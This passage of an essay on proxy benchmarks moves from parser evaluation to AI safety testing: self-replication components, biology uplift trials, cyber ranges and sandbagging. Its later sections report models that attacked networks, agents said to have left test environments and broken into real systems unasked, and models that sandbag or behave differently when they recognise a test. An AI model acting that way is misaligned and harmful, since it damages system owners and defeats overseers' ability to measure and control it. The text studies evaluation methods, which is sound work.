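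In the invented example, the phone test predicts 81% of the variation in contract scores (0.90²), so it can give a quick estimate for a new model even though grammar isn't the cause. But the general average alone predicts 86.5%, and adding the phone test raises this only to about 86.8%. An evaluator who already has the average learns almost nothing from the phone test, and might as well keep whichever is cheaper to run.

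Such forecasts work as long as new models resemble the old ones. They are most likely to fail when a developer trains specifically for the proxy. Suppose a company adds 100,000 sentences about cracked phones to the training data and the phone score rises by 10 points. The old correlation predicts much better contract analysis, but the training may not have improved general capability. The gain on contracts then depends on how much improving this one skill improves contract analysis, which the comparison between models did not measure.

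## Looking behind the average: rare constructions and unfamiliar text

A conversion rate treats every point on the proxy benchmark as equal. But a parser can gain a point by getting thousands of easy brackets right slightly more often, or by learning one difficult construction it used to get wrong, and one gain may be much more useful to the parser's users than the other. Bracket F1 is much like an average over all the decisions in the test sentences, and most of those decisions are easy.

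Suppose that 2% of a parser's decisions carry the meaning a user cares about, and that the parser gets half of these wrong and everything else right:

overall score = 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 = 99

A parser that gets half of the decisions that matter wrong loses one point. The overall score is the parser's average accuracy across the kinds of decision, weighted by each kind's share of the test. Those shares depend on what text the test's makers collected, so they can be wrong for a particular user. A parser that gets 96% of the common decisions and 50% of the rare ones right scores about 95 on the newspaper text. If 30% of the requests to a question-answering service depend on the rare kind, the same parser scores 0.70 × 96 + 0.30 × 50 = 82 there.

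Most phrases in a real treebank are short ones such as "the driver", as Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) point out in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*. They compared two parsers built on BERT. The first scores each group of words separately, and the second takes account of the part of the tree it has already built. Their F1 scores on the newspaper sentences of section 23 were practically equal, at 95.6 and 95.7, but the first got the whole tree right in 55% of sentences and the second in 57%. Even with an F1 near 96, then, each parser made at least one mistake in more than two-fifths of the sentences. On other English text, the second parser was clearly better at groups longer than about 30 to 40 words.

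### Links between distant words

In "the phone that the inspector said the driver had cracked", "phone" is the object of "cracked", although the two words are eight positions apart. Linguists call this an unbounded dependency because there is no limit on the number of clauses that can come between the two words.

Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009), in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, tested five parsers on seven constructions of this kind, with 80 test sentences for each. They took the questions from a question-answering competition and the other sentences from the Penn Treebank, leaving out the sections that most parsers train on. They marked only the long-distance links and counted how many each parser recovered. These are the percentages for three of the parsers, with the inspector and driver standing in for the original examples:

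| Construction | Share of treebank sentences | C&C | Enju | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the driver who cracked the phone | 7.4 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| the phone the driver cracked | 2.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 1.1 |
| the phone that the driver cracked | 1.4 | 59.3 | 47.3 | 22.0 |
| what the driver cracked | 1.3 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 64.3 |
| the driver dropped and the inspector photographed the phone | 1.2 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
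| the phone that the inspector said was cracked | 0.4 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 10.6 |
| What did the driver crack? | – | 27.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 |
| All links | – | 53.6 | 54.4 | 38.1 |

C&C and Enju use grammars that can represent these links, but they found only a little over half of them. The Stanford parser, an ordinary treebank parser that scores about 86 on section 23, nearly matched them on phrases like "the driver who cracked the phone". But it found almost none of the links in phrases like "the phone the driver cracked", where no word like "that" introduces the clause. A fourth system added long-distance links to the output of Charniak and Johnson's parser and recovered 36%. That parser scores about 91 on section 23, five points above Stanford's, so the ranking by bracket score did not hold for these links, although the added step may have lost some that could have been recovered from the parser's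 output.

Parsers could score around 90 despite such failures because the constructions involved are rare. In the *Wall Street Journal* sentences that Rimell and colleagues examined, the six constructions with known frequencies appeared about 22 times per 100 sentences. Sentences in section 23 average 23.5 words, and each word has one link to its head, so the long-distance links make up roughly 0.22 / 23.5, or 0.9%, of the total. Missing 60% of them would lower a link-based score by about half a point. Bracket F1 may fall even less, since evalb deletes the invisible elements that record these links in the treebank.

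Rimell and colleagues argue that rare cases matter because users notice them. If someone asks "What do frogs eat?" and the system answers "herons", it has read the object of the question as its subject, and the rarity of such questions in newspapers doesn't make the answer any more useful. The test measures only recall, so a program that linked every word to every other word would get full marks. The researchers also had to do much of the matching by hand because each parser labelled its links differently. When they ran C&C with a model trained specially on questions, its score on object questions rose from 27.5% to 81.2%, which suggests that a low score needn't be permanent.

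### Common constructions with low scores

Bender, Flickinger and colleagues (2011), in *Parser Evaluation over Local and Non-Local Deep Dependencies in a Large Corpus*, found that parsers could do just as badly on short-distance links as on long-distance ones, the more obvious source of trouble. They chose ten constructions, only three of which involve long distances, and collected 100 examples of each from Wikipedia. The constructions' frequency ranged from 0.07% of sentences, for adjectives like "hard" in "copies are hard to find", to about 5%, for gerunds like "accessing" in "accessing the website". Two annotators marked the links independently, initially agreed on 79% of the sentences, and settled the rest together.

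Each of the seven parsers tested found fewer than 10% of the links for at least one construction. Most found the links in gerunds and in combinations such as "threw out". They did worse on phrases like "each team facing the other teams twice", which are added to a sentence without a linking word. One link connects such a phrase to the rest of the sentence and another connects it to its own subject, and no parser found more than a third of whichever kind was harder. Most parsers also failed to recognise that "it" in "it is suggested that the crew were drunk" refers to nothing.

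Five of the seven parsers did well on sentences like the one about the inspector's promise to leave, which tested whether the parser linked "leave" to the right person. Evalb does not score this link, so the standard score left out a skill that these parsers had. However, the example that Bender and colleagues print, about a man who retired but continued to paint, has only one person in it, which makes it easier than choosing between the inspector and the driver.

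Some of the failures come from the training data. The Penn Treebank treats a word like "gritty-eyed" as a single adjective, without marking that the eyes are gritty, so a parser trained only on the treebank gets no examples of that relation. The low score is still informative for anyone who needs the relation, but a better learning method would not raise it without better annotation. The test may also be biased, because the researchers used a hand-written grammar to search Wikipedia for examples. People checked every example the grammar found, but constructions it missed could not enter the test.

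### Sorting the errors by cause

A targeted test only covers constructions that somebody thought of in advance. Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, started instead from all the mistakes that thirteen parsers and parser variants made on section 23. Their program works in three steps:

1. List the brackets that the parser added or missed.
2. Repair the tree by moving, adding or deleting groups, and put all the bracket errors that one repair fixes into the same pile.
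3. Name the pile after the repair. If a prepositional phrase such as "with the cracked phone" had to move, the mistake is an attachment error.

This corrects the distortion in bracket counts that Carroll and colleagues objected to. In "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", a parser that attaches "in 1986" to "Applied" makes one mistake but gets seven brackets wrong.

The best system in the comparison had an F1 of 92.07, and these were some of its errors over the 2,416 sentences:

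| Type of error | Mistakes | Wrong brackets | Brackets per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching a prepositional phrase | 846 | 1,455 | 1.7 |
| Grouping a single word | 490 | 490 | 1.0 |
| Attaching a clause | 385 | 913 | 2.4 |
| Joining phrases with "and" or "or" | 209 | 557 | 2.7 |

Prepositional phrases were the largest source of wrong brackets for every parser. They are also common, so the best parser's 846 mistakes should be compared with the total number of such phrases. The training sections contain 95,581 in about 40,000 sentences, and at the same frequency section 23 would have about 5,800. The best parser therefore got very roughly one in seven wrong. Some phrases can attach in only one place, so its error rate on the ambiguous ones must be higher. A reader who saw only the overall score of 92 would probably not guess that the parser made so many mistakes on the kind of phrase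 that makes the inspector's sentence ambiguous.

Progress was also uneven across types of error. Between Collins's parser of 1997 and the best system of 2012, total bracket error fell by more than a third. Clause attachment errors fell by only 24%, and errors where the parser found the right group but mislabeled it fell by 29%.

### Away from the *Wall Street Journal*

Section 23 comes from the same newspaper as the training sections. In *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, Gildea (2001) tested a newspaper-trained parser on the Brown Corpus, whose treebank is largely fiction. According to *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006), the parser's F1 was 86.4 on newspaper sentences of up to 40 words and 80.6 on Brown. Training it on Brown instead raised its Brown score to 84.0, so unfamiliarity explains more than half of the loss. The rest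 may be because the Brown treebank is smaller or its sentences are harder.

McClosky and colleagues then recovered most of a similar loss without using any hand-parsed sentences from Brown. Charniak's parser scored 89.7 on the newspaper but 82.9 on Brown. Adding a second program to choose among the parser's 50 best trees raised the Brown score to 85.2. Next they ran this combination on 2.5 million unannotated sentences from the *Los Angeles Times* and retrained the parser on the resulting trees, which raised the score to 87.8. A system trained entirely on Brown scored 88.4. Surprisingly, more newspaper text helped a lot with fiction, probably because the original training set was too small to cover many ordinary words and combinations of words.

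The losses were larger on informal writing. The best parser in Kummerfeld and colleagues' comparison scored between 83.6 and 85.9 on the parts of Brown but only 81.2 on e-mail. A disproportionate number of the extra mistakes involved clauses and words like "and". Others came from web addresses, phone numbers and spellings such as "out ta here", which rarely if ever appear in the newspaper.

Pretraining might have been expected to solve this, because a model like BERT has read far more than one newspaper. Fried and colleagues trained the same parser on newspaper trees with and without BERT and tested both versions on other text:

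| Test text | F1 without pretraining | F1 with BERT | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, section 23 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 50% |
| Brown Corpus | 85.6 | 93.5 | 55% |
| Web text | 79.1 | 89.3 | 49% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 80.3 | 87.8 | 38% |

With pretraining, the gap between newspaper and web text shrank from 12.4 points to 6.4. But the parser made about two and a half times as many errors on web text as on newspaper text both before and after pretraining. For biomedical text, this ratio rose from 2.3 to 2.9. The change in points matters to someone who corrects the parses by hand, because there are fewer mistakes to fix. The ratio is better evidence of whether pretraining specifically removed the parser's dependence on newspaper text, and it gives little support for that claim. In Chinese, the gap between the standard test and broadcast conversations stayed at 16 points.

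BERT's training text, which consisted of books and Wikipedia, may partly explain why the gains were largest on Brown and smallest on biomedical abstracts. The researchers also adjusted BERT's weights while training on the newspaper trees, which could have made it less general. Using a later hand-annotated treebank with five kinds of text, Yang, Cui and colleagues concluded in *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing* that neural parsers still generalise weakly outside the news, though BERT helped significantly.

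These results give more support to section 23 as a way of ranking parsers. Among the four parsers without pretraining that Fried and colleagues compared, the best and worst on newspaper text were also the best and worst on every other kind of English text tested. The other two were level on newspaper text, but their order varied on the other kinds. Someone could therefore choose a parser by its newspaper score, but would be badly wrong to expect the same score on e-mail.

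### SyntaxNet and the stove

In May 2016 Google released a parser called SyntaxNet, which linked 94.6% of words in the *Wall Street Journal* test to the right head. Google called it the world's most accurate parser and said "we are approaching human performance". Fernando Pereira of Google told *Wired*, "You don't have to worry about parsing," and said the company wanted researchers to move on to deeper questions of meaning.

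Fong, in *Adversarial Testing of Statistical Parsers*, checked the comparison with people by using sentences from a psychology experiment. In 2002 Matthew Traxler had written 78 garden-path sentences, which lead a reader towards a wrong analysis before the end puts it right. There were 26 of each of three types:

- As the woman was cleaning the stove began to heat up.
- When Sue tripped the table fell over and the vase was broken.
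- When the tiger appeared the lion roared very loudly.

In the first, a reader takes "the stove" to be what the woman was cleaning, until "began" turns up without a subject. People slow down at that point and then recover. The second type makes the wrong reading implausible, since Sue is unlikely to have tripped a table, and in the third the verb can't take an object at all. Fong gave parsers the complete sentences and checked how they related the noun and the two verbs. UDPipe and AllenNLP are other neural parsers, and the Berkeley parser is an older, grammar-based one:

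| Parser | Result on the three types |
|---|---|
| Google, commercial version of 2018 | 62%, 65%, 73% |
| UDPipe | 69%, 73%, 81% |
| AllenNLP | 23% to 43% |
| Berkeley | 100% on all three |

AllenNLP's published score on newspaper text was 95.6, a point above SyntaxNet's. Google's commercial parser was also better than the 2016 release of SyntaxNet, so that release would probably not have done any better on the stove sentence. In "When the captain was sailing the truck crossed over the bridge", both Google's parser and UDPipe wrongly made "the truck" the object of "sailing".

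The groups are small. Google's 62% is 16 sentences out of 26, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 78%, so the differences between its three results could easily be chance. The gap between Google's results and human readers is too large to be chance, at least if readers recover as reliably as Fong assumes. The garden-path test cannot refute the 2016 claim, which was about newspaper text. But it does undermine the inference that because a parser is "approaching human performance" on one newspaper, we don't have to worry about parsing.

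The Berkeley parser got all 78 sentences right, but the noun belongs with the second verb in every one, so a parser that always put it there would also get a perfect score without using any knowledge about stoves. Fong tested for this rule with six sentences such as "That the Giants lost the World Series really sucks", where following it would make the World Series the thing that sucks. The Berkeley parser did no better than Google's and UDPipe on these sentences, but it did not follow the rule either. An older version of the Stanford parser got all six right, and AllenNLP did better than Google's parser.

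Fong's introduction calls the Berkeley result "purely artifactual", which is more than the six sentences can show. They rule out the simplest explanation for the perfect score and leave the real one unknown. They do show that full marks on one construction didn't carry over to a neighbouring one. A test in which the same answer is always right can't separate a skill from a habit, so its author should add matching sentences with the opposite answer:

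- As the inspector was photographing the driver smiled.
- As the inspector was photographing the driver it rained.

In the first sentence the driver smiles, and in the second the driver is the person in the photograph. A parser has to use the words after "driver" to get both right.

### Rare cases and rewordings for language models

The same checks work for language models but are harder to apply. A parser's developers knew exactly which 40,000 sentences it was trained on, but outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which test items are unfamiliar to it. They can instead write new items, reword old ones, or give more weight to hard ones.

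*Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* argues that easy sentences are over-represented in the Penn Treebank and can inflate scores. The study sorted sentences into eight levels of complexity, drew equal numbers from each, and compared results on this balanced sample with those on a random sample of the same size. The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, fell from an F1 of 29.2 on the random sample to 26.1 on the balanced one, and GPT-3.5 fell from 21.2 to 19.5. These models were already doing badly on the random sample, so the study does not show a high score collapsing. If anything, it suggests that sentence complexity was a smaller problem for them than the task itself.

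GPT-3.5's overall F1 of 21 combines very different results across tasks. On the random sample, its F1 averaged 37.5 for kinds of words, such as nouns and verbs, 4.0 for phrases, and 0.0 for clauses and other larger units. For nouns alone F1 was 66, yet the model did not produce a complete list for any of the 334 sentences with more than one noun. For determiners, words like "the" and "a", it succeeded in only 2 of 635 sentences, a rate so low that an evaluator should suspect the format. A model that can identify determiners may still fail by writing "the" only once for a sentence that contains it twice.

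GPT-4's judgements of ambiguous attachments are a clearer example of a high score falling, in this case sharply, when the prompt no longer pointed to the phrase to check. GPT-4 could evidently make the judgement, but with the vaguer prompt it failed to notice where one was needed. That would matter to someone who wanted an automatic proofreader, though it would hardly matter to someone who only asks about particular phrases.

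### Missing skill or unnatural test

It is easy to alter test items so that a parser's score drops, but the drop is hard to interpret. Traxler's sentences leave out a comma that most editors would put after the opening clause, and with the comma "the stove" is no longer ambiguous. An evaluator could run all 78 sentences again with commas. If a parser then got nearly everything right, it would have the grammar but rely on punctuation to use it. This would be a minor weakness for newspaper articles but a serious one for e-mails or speech transcripts, so whether the test is unnatural depends on the text the system will have to handle.

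It also helps to test the altered items on people. If competent readers get them right, as they eventually do with the stove, the items are hard but fair. If readers fail or disagree, a model's low score is weak evidence of what it lacks.

If the test asks a model who had the cracked phone, an evaluator might try these changes:

| Change | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| New people, objects and places | The model had memorised items or depends on familiar combinations of words |
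| The same question in other words | The model is sensitive to the prompt. Several wordings are needed before blaming its grammar |
| A context that makes the less likely reading true | The model goes by which words usually belong together |
| Missing commas and typing errors | A real weakness if users write that way |

The third change is the closest to the old parsing problem. Suppose the text says that the inspector had only a phone and the driver was holding a camera, then continues, "The inspector photographed the driver with the camera." A reader who has followed the story will understand that "with the camera" describes the driver. But a model that relies on word associations, as Collins's parser did, will conclude that the inspector used the camera, because people usually take photographs with cameras. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so this mistake would hardly lower an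 average, but it is the one the test is meant to detect.

The number of items matters as much as their design. With 200 separate items in each version, a fall from 95% to 90% is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 26 items it would be too small to detect. Using the same sentences in both versions makes the comparison more precise, because the evaluator can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If a rewording turns 20 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, the average barely moves even though the rewording changed whether 38 answers were correct.

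## Using component tests as evidence about safety

Engineers could test a parser inside a working application, but safety evaluators often can't do the equivalent. Nobody can responsibly find out whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus by letting novices make one. Evaluators therefore test components of the dangerous task, or a harmless imitation of it, and people then claim that an ability is absent or present, as they did with parsers:

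- The model fails a component, so it cannot do the whole task. This holds only if the component is necessary and the elicitation was thorough.
- The model passes the components, so it can do the whole task. This holds only if the components are sufficient together, and if the model can also combine them, often without anyone noticing.

A low parsing score did not show that a model lacked the skills needed to answer questions well, since models could do so while drawing terrible trees. In safety work, a developer may release a dangerous model if it wrongly concludes that the model lacks a harmful ability, or withhold a useful one if it wrongly concludes that the model has that ability. Many scores simply follow general capability, but that matters less here because a model that can break into a network is dangerous however it gained the skill.

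### Ten steps at 90%

Take a task with ten steps, and a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on the others, the chance of completing all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model that scores 90% on each step would finish the task about 35% of the time. Small gains near the top make a large difference. Raising every step from 90% to 99% raises the completion rate from 35% to 90%, whereas raising every step from 50% to 60% raises it only from 0.1% to 0.6%. An evaluator who tracks only the component scores could see large gains that make no practical difference, followed by a small one that makes the task feasible.

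The calculation assumes that one failure ends the attempt. A model that notices its mistakes can do much better:

| Rule for failures | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Any failure ends the attempt | 35% |
| One retry at each step | 90% |
| No retries within an attempt, but five attempts from the start | 88% |
| Unlimited retries, but half of all failures end the attempt | 58% |

The last row most resembles a real intrusion, where some mistakes only waste time and others alert a guard. In this row, each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, gets the model caught 5% of the time and lets it try again 5% of the time, so the model completes the step with probability 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95%.

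Independence between steps is also a strong assumption. Without it, a model that scores 90% on each of ten steps could complete the whole task anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. The rate is 0% if every attempt fails at exactly one step, and 90% if the failures at all ten steps occur in the same 10% of attempts. The only way to narrow this range is to have the model do the steps in sequence.

### Self-replication in pieces

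A model would self-replicate if it made working copies of itself on other computers without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies this with a benchmark called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks cover four parts of the process:

1. Obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.
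2. Obtaining computing power, for instance by passing a financial service's identity check and paying a cloud provider.
3. Installing a copy on the new computers.
4. Keeping access to those computers so that the copy can go on running.

AISI tracked 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%.

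An average of 60% can describe very different models. Suppose the four parts had success rates of 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, which average 60%. A model that had one try at each, in order, would complete all four only 7% of the time. If later training raised the two weak parts to 80%, the average would rise by 22.5 points and the chance of completing the sequence from 7% to 46%. These numbers are invented, but AISI found similar unevenness. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access.

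AISI cautions that its test tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and that a model in the real world would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. It judged that the models it had tested, released up to October 2025, were unlikely to do this, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Claims that a model cannot do something need just as much care. A model doesn't have to steal its weights if anyone can download them, and a human accomplice could open the cloud account. A component may therefore be necessary for one model but not for another.

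### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

In biology, most component tests consist of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test describes experiments that have gone wrong and asks for the likely cause. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on the test in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By early 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

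The same article reports a much less quoted figure of 28% for novices who took the test with help from language models. That is higher than the experts' score but only about half of what the latest models scored alone. The novices may not have used those models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, they apparently didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. A novice may not know which details to give a model or which of its answers to distrust.

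AISI's results suggest that models give more useful help. Non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also says novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rates.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came as close as was safe to running the experiment that the written tests stood in for. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters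 that normally block dangerous requests. Staff gave neither group any technical instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
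| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The table also illustrates how steps combine when people perform them. More than two-thirds of the AI group could grow cells, but only one in nineteen completed the sequence.

The difference in the main outcome is far too small to show that AI hurt, and it is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

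After seeing how few had finished, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, and grew its cells about six days sooner. This looks like a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis deserves less weight than one fixed in advance.

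Strong test scores probably led to so little partly because hands-on skill is hard to pick up from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials in the DNA task. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, later analysed the participants' transcripts with the research organisation RAND. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

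That affects how long the result will stay relevant. If novices had failed only because pipetting is difficult, a more knowledgeable model would not help much, but newer models could correct wrong advice. The trial's upper limit of about 2.6 applies to novices with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk, and they tested no 2026 models. The trial does show that a score twice as high as the experts' is compatible with little or no practical advantage, so an evaluator can't infer the size of the danger from a later model's test score either.

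It is still unclear whether practice with the model matters. In AISI's internal studies, participants who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant relation between the two for the cell task, but their estimate was positive and very imprecise, so the findings may not conflict.

### From single hacking challenges to whole networks

Cybersecurity evaluators can let a model attack a fairly realistic imitation of the target, but they started by testing component skills. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the Anthropic model succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model could complete any.

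AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce that difference, but so could a very small improvement. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, with no retries, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about a 98% chance to finish six times in ten.

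OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better on isolated tasks than on a full network. It solved five of AISI's six longest isolated tasks every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. It finished the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts. The isolated tasks leave little room to measure further improvement in such a model, though that improvement could matter a great deal on a network.

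The two AISI reports also contain an example of a "cannot" claim that would have been wrong. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is about attacking industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model could not attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network and its ability to attack the equipment was hardly tested. In May, the newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

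Elicitation also changes the results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed about 13% as much text processing as the original to reach a 25% success rate. An attacker with more time or money than the testers might get better results from the same model.

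No one was defending either of those networks, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

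The same models differed much less on isolated challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two groups of single tasks, simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. These tasks differ from AISI's, so nobody should calculate one result from the other. Still, gaps of 6 and 15 points on components accompanied a gap of 100 points on a whole network, which is roughly what we would expect when a task requires a chain of steps.

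Zero Energy still falls short of a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards off.
- The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion.
- One of the protections built into Windows was off for technical reasons.
- An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

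The last item accidentally removed a component from the test, so the result measures what the models can do once they are partly inside. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre added that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular saw no progress in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Overall, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may be because Irregular defined "hardened" more strictly than AISI did, or used a different starting position.

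Other differences suggest greater danger. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models could do better with improved tools or a human partner. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

### Break-ins to real systems

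In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a person directing them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the hack as autonomous and links to a report that 700 agents worked together on it through unsanctioned message boards. Later that year, *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, mentioned other cases where agents left their test environments and attacked real systems, including those of Australia's health ministry and US government portals. UNIAN gave no details, so these cases are weak evidence.

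A break-in to a real system shows, without any argument about whether the component skills are sufficient, that models of that kind can do this outside a simulation. AISI's tests on simulated networks were meant to measure only ability, since AISI told the models to attack. The Hugging Face case is evidence that models may also use that ability when nobody wants them to.

Incidents are poor evidence about how often such attacks succeed. We hear about the break-ins that someone noticed and disclosed, and we don't know how many attempts failed or how well the victims had protected themselves. The Jakarta Post also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but "AI-assisted" could mean that the attackers needed AI for most of the work or only for a small part of it.

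The lack of incidents is even harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics' argument about Mythos Preview from earlier in 2026: GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is reasonable evidence against the most alarming predictions. But safeguards may have prevented some attacks, and criminals may simply have needed more time. The sceptics treat the absence of a disaster as evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause one, which is valid only if somebody with access was seriously trying.

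### Models that can recognise a test

Most of these mistakes have a counterpart in the parsing record, so it has been a fairly good guide so far. It stops being a good guide when the system can tell that it is being tested. A parser could not recognise section 23 or do badly on purpose, so a low score had to come from a bug, a mismatch of formats or a missing skill, and an engineer could look for each.

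With a language model, another possible explanation is deliberate underperformance, which evaluators call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that some models can sandbag when a researcher instructs them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. To see whether models also did this without instruction, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

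How reassuring it is to find zero cases in 2,700 transcripts depends on how often the monitor detects sandbagging. If it caught every case, and the transcripts were a fair sample, the true rate would probably be below about 3 / 2,700, or 0.1%. If it caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1%, and nobody knows its detection rate for sandbagging that arises on its own. The check also depends on models writing out their reasoning. AISI expects that more capable models may do complicated tasks with fewer written steps, which would give a monitor less evidence to check. In May 2026 AISI published a separate report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

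Sandbagging makes low scores on tests of ability harder to trust, because a model can deliberately fail a test it could have passed. High scores stay informative, as long as the model hasn't found a shortcut or seen the answers, because a model can't take over a 32-step network by pretending. The reverse is true for tests of behaviour. A model that leaves a system alone when it has the chance to attack may do so only because it recognised the test.

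An evaluator who wants to rely on a low score should therefore look for other evidence that the ability is missing, such as similar scores under quite different instructions or after further training on the task. Parsers did not need these checks, and the parsing record provides no evidence about how well the checks work.

### Acting on a proxy or waiting for a trial

Some developers have committed to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

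In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its next model might be at this level, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company had delayed GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI's assessment combined benchmarks with tests by experts. Zero Energy, which closely resembles the second condition, came almost four months later. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the announcement, the models' behaviour there supported OpenAI's rating. If OpenAI had waited for this more direct test, it would have gone almost four months without the extra precautions.

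The general case for such thresholds rests on unequal costs. If p is the probability that a model makes a disaster possible, H the harm that precautions would prevent, and C their cost, then precautions are worth taking when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm would be a thousand times the cost of a precaution, a probability of harm above 0.1% is enough to justify the precaution. A proxy benchmark can't prove that a model is dangerous, but its results may easily raise the estimated probability above that threshold. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the leading developers already had newer models.

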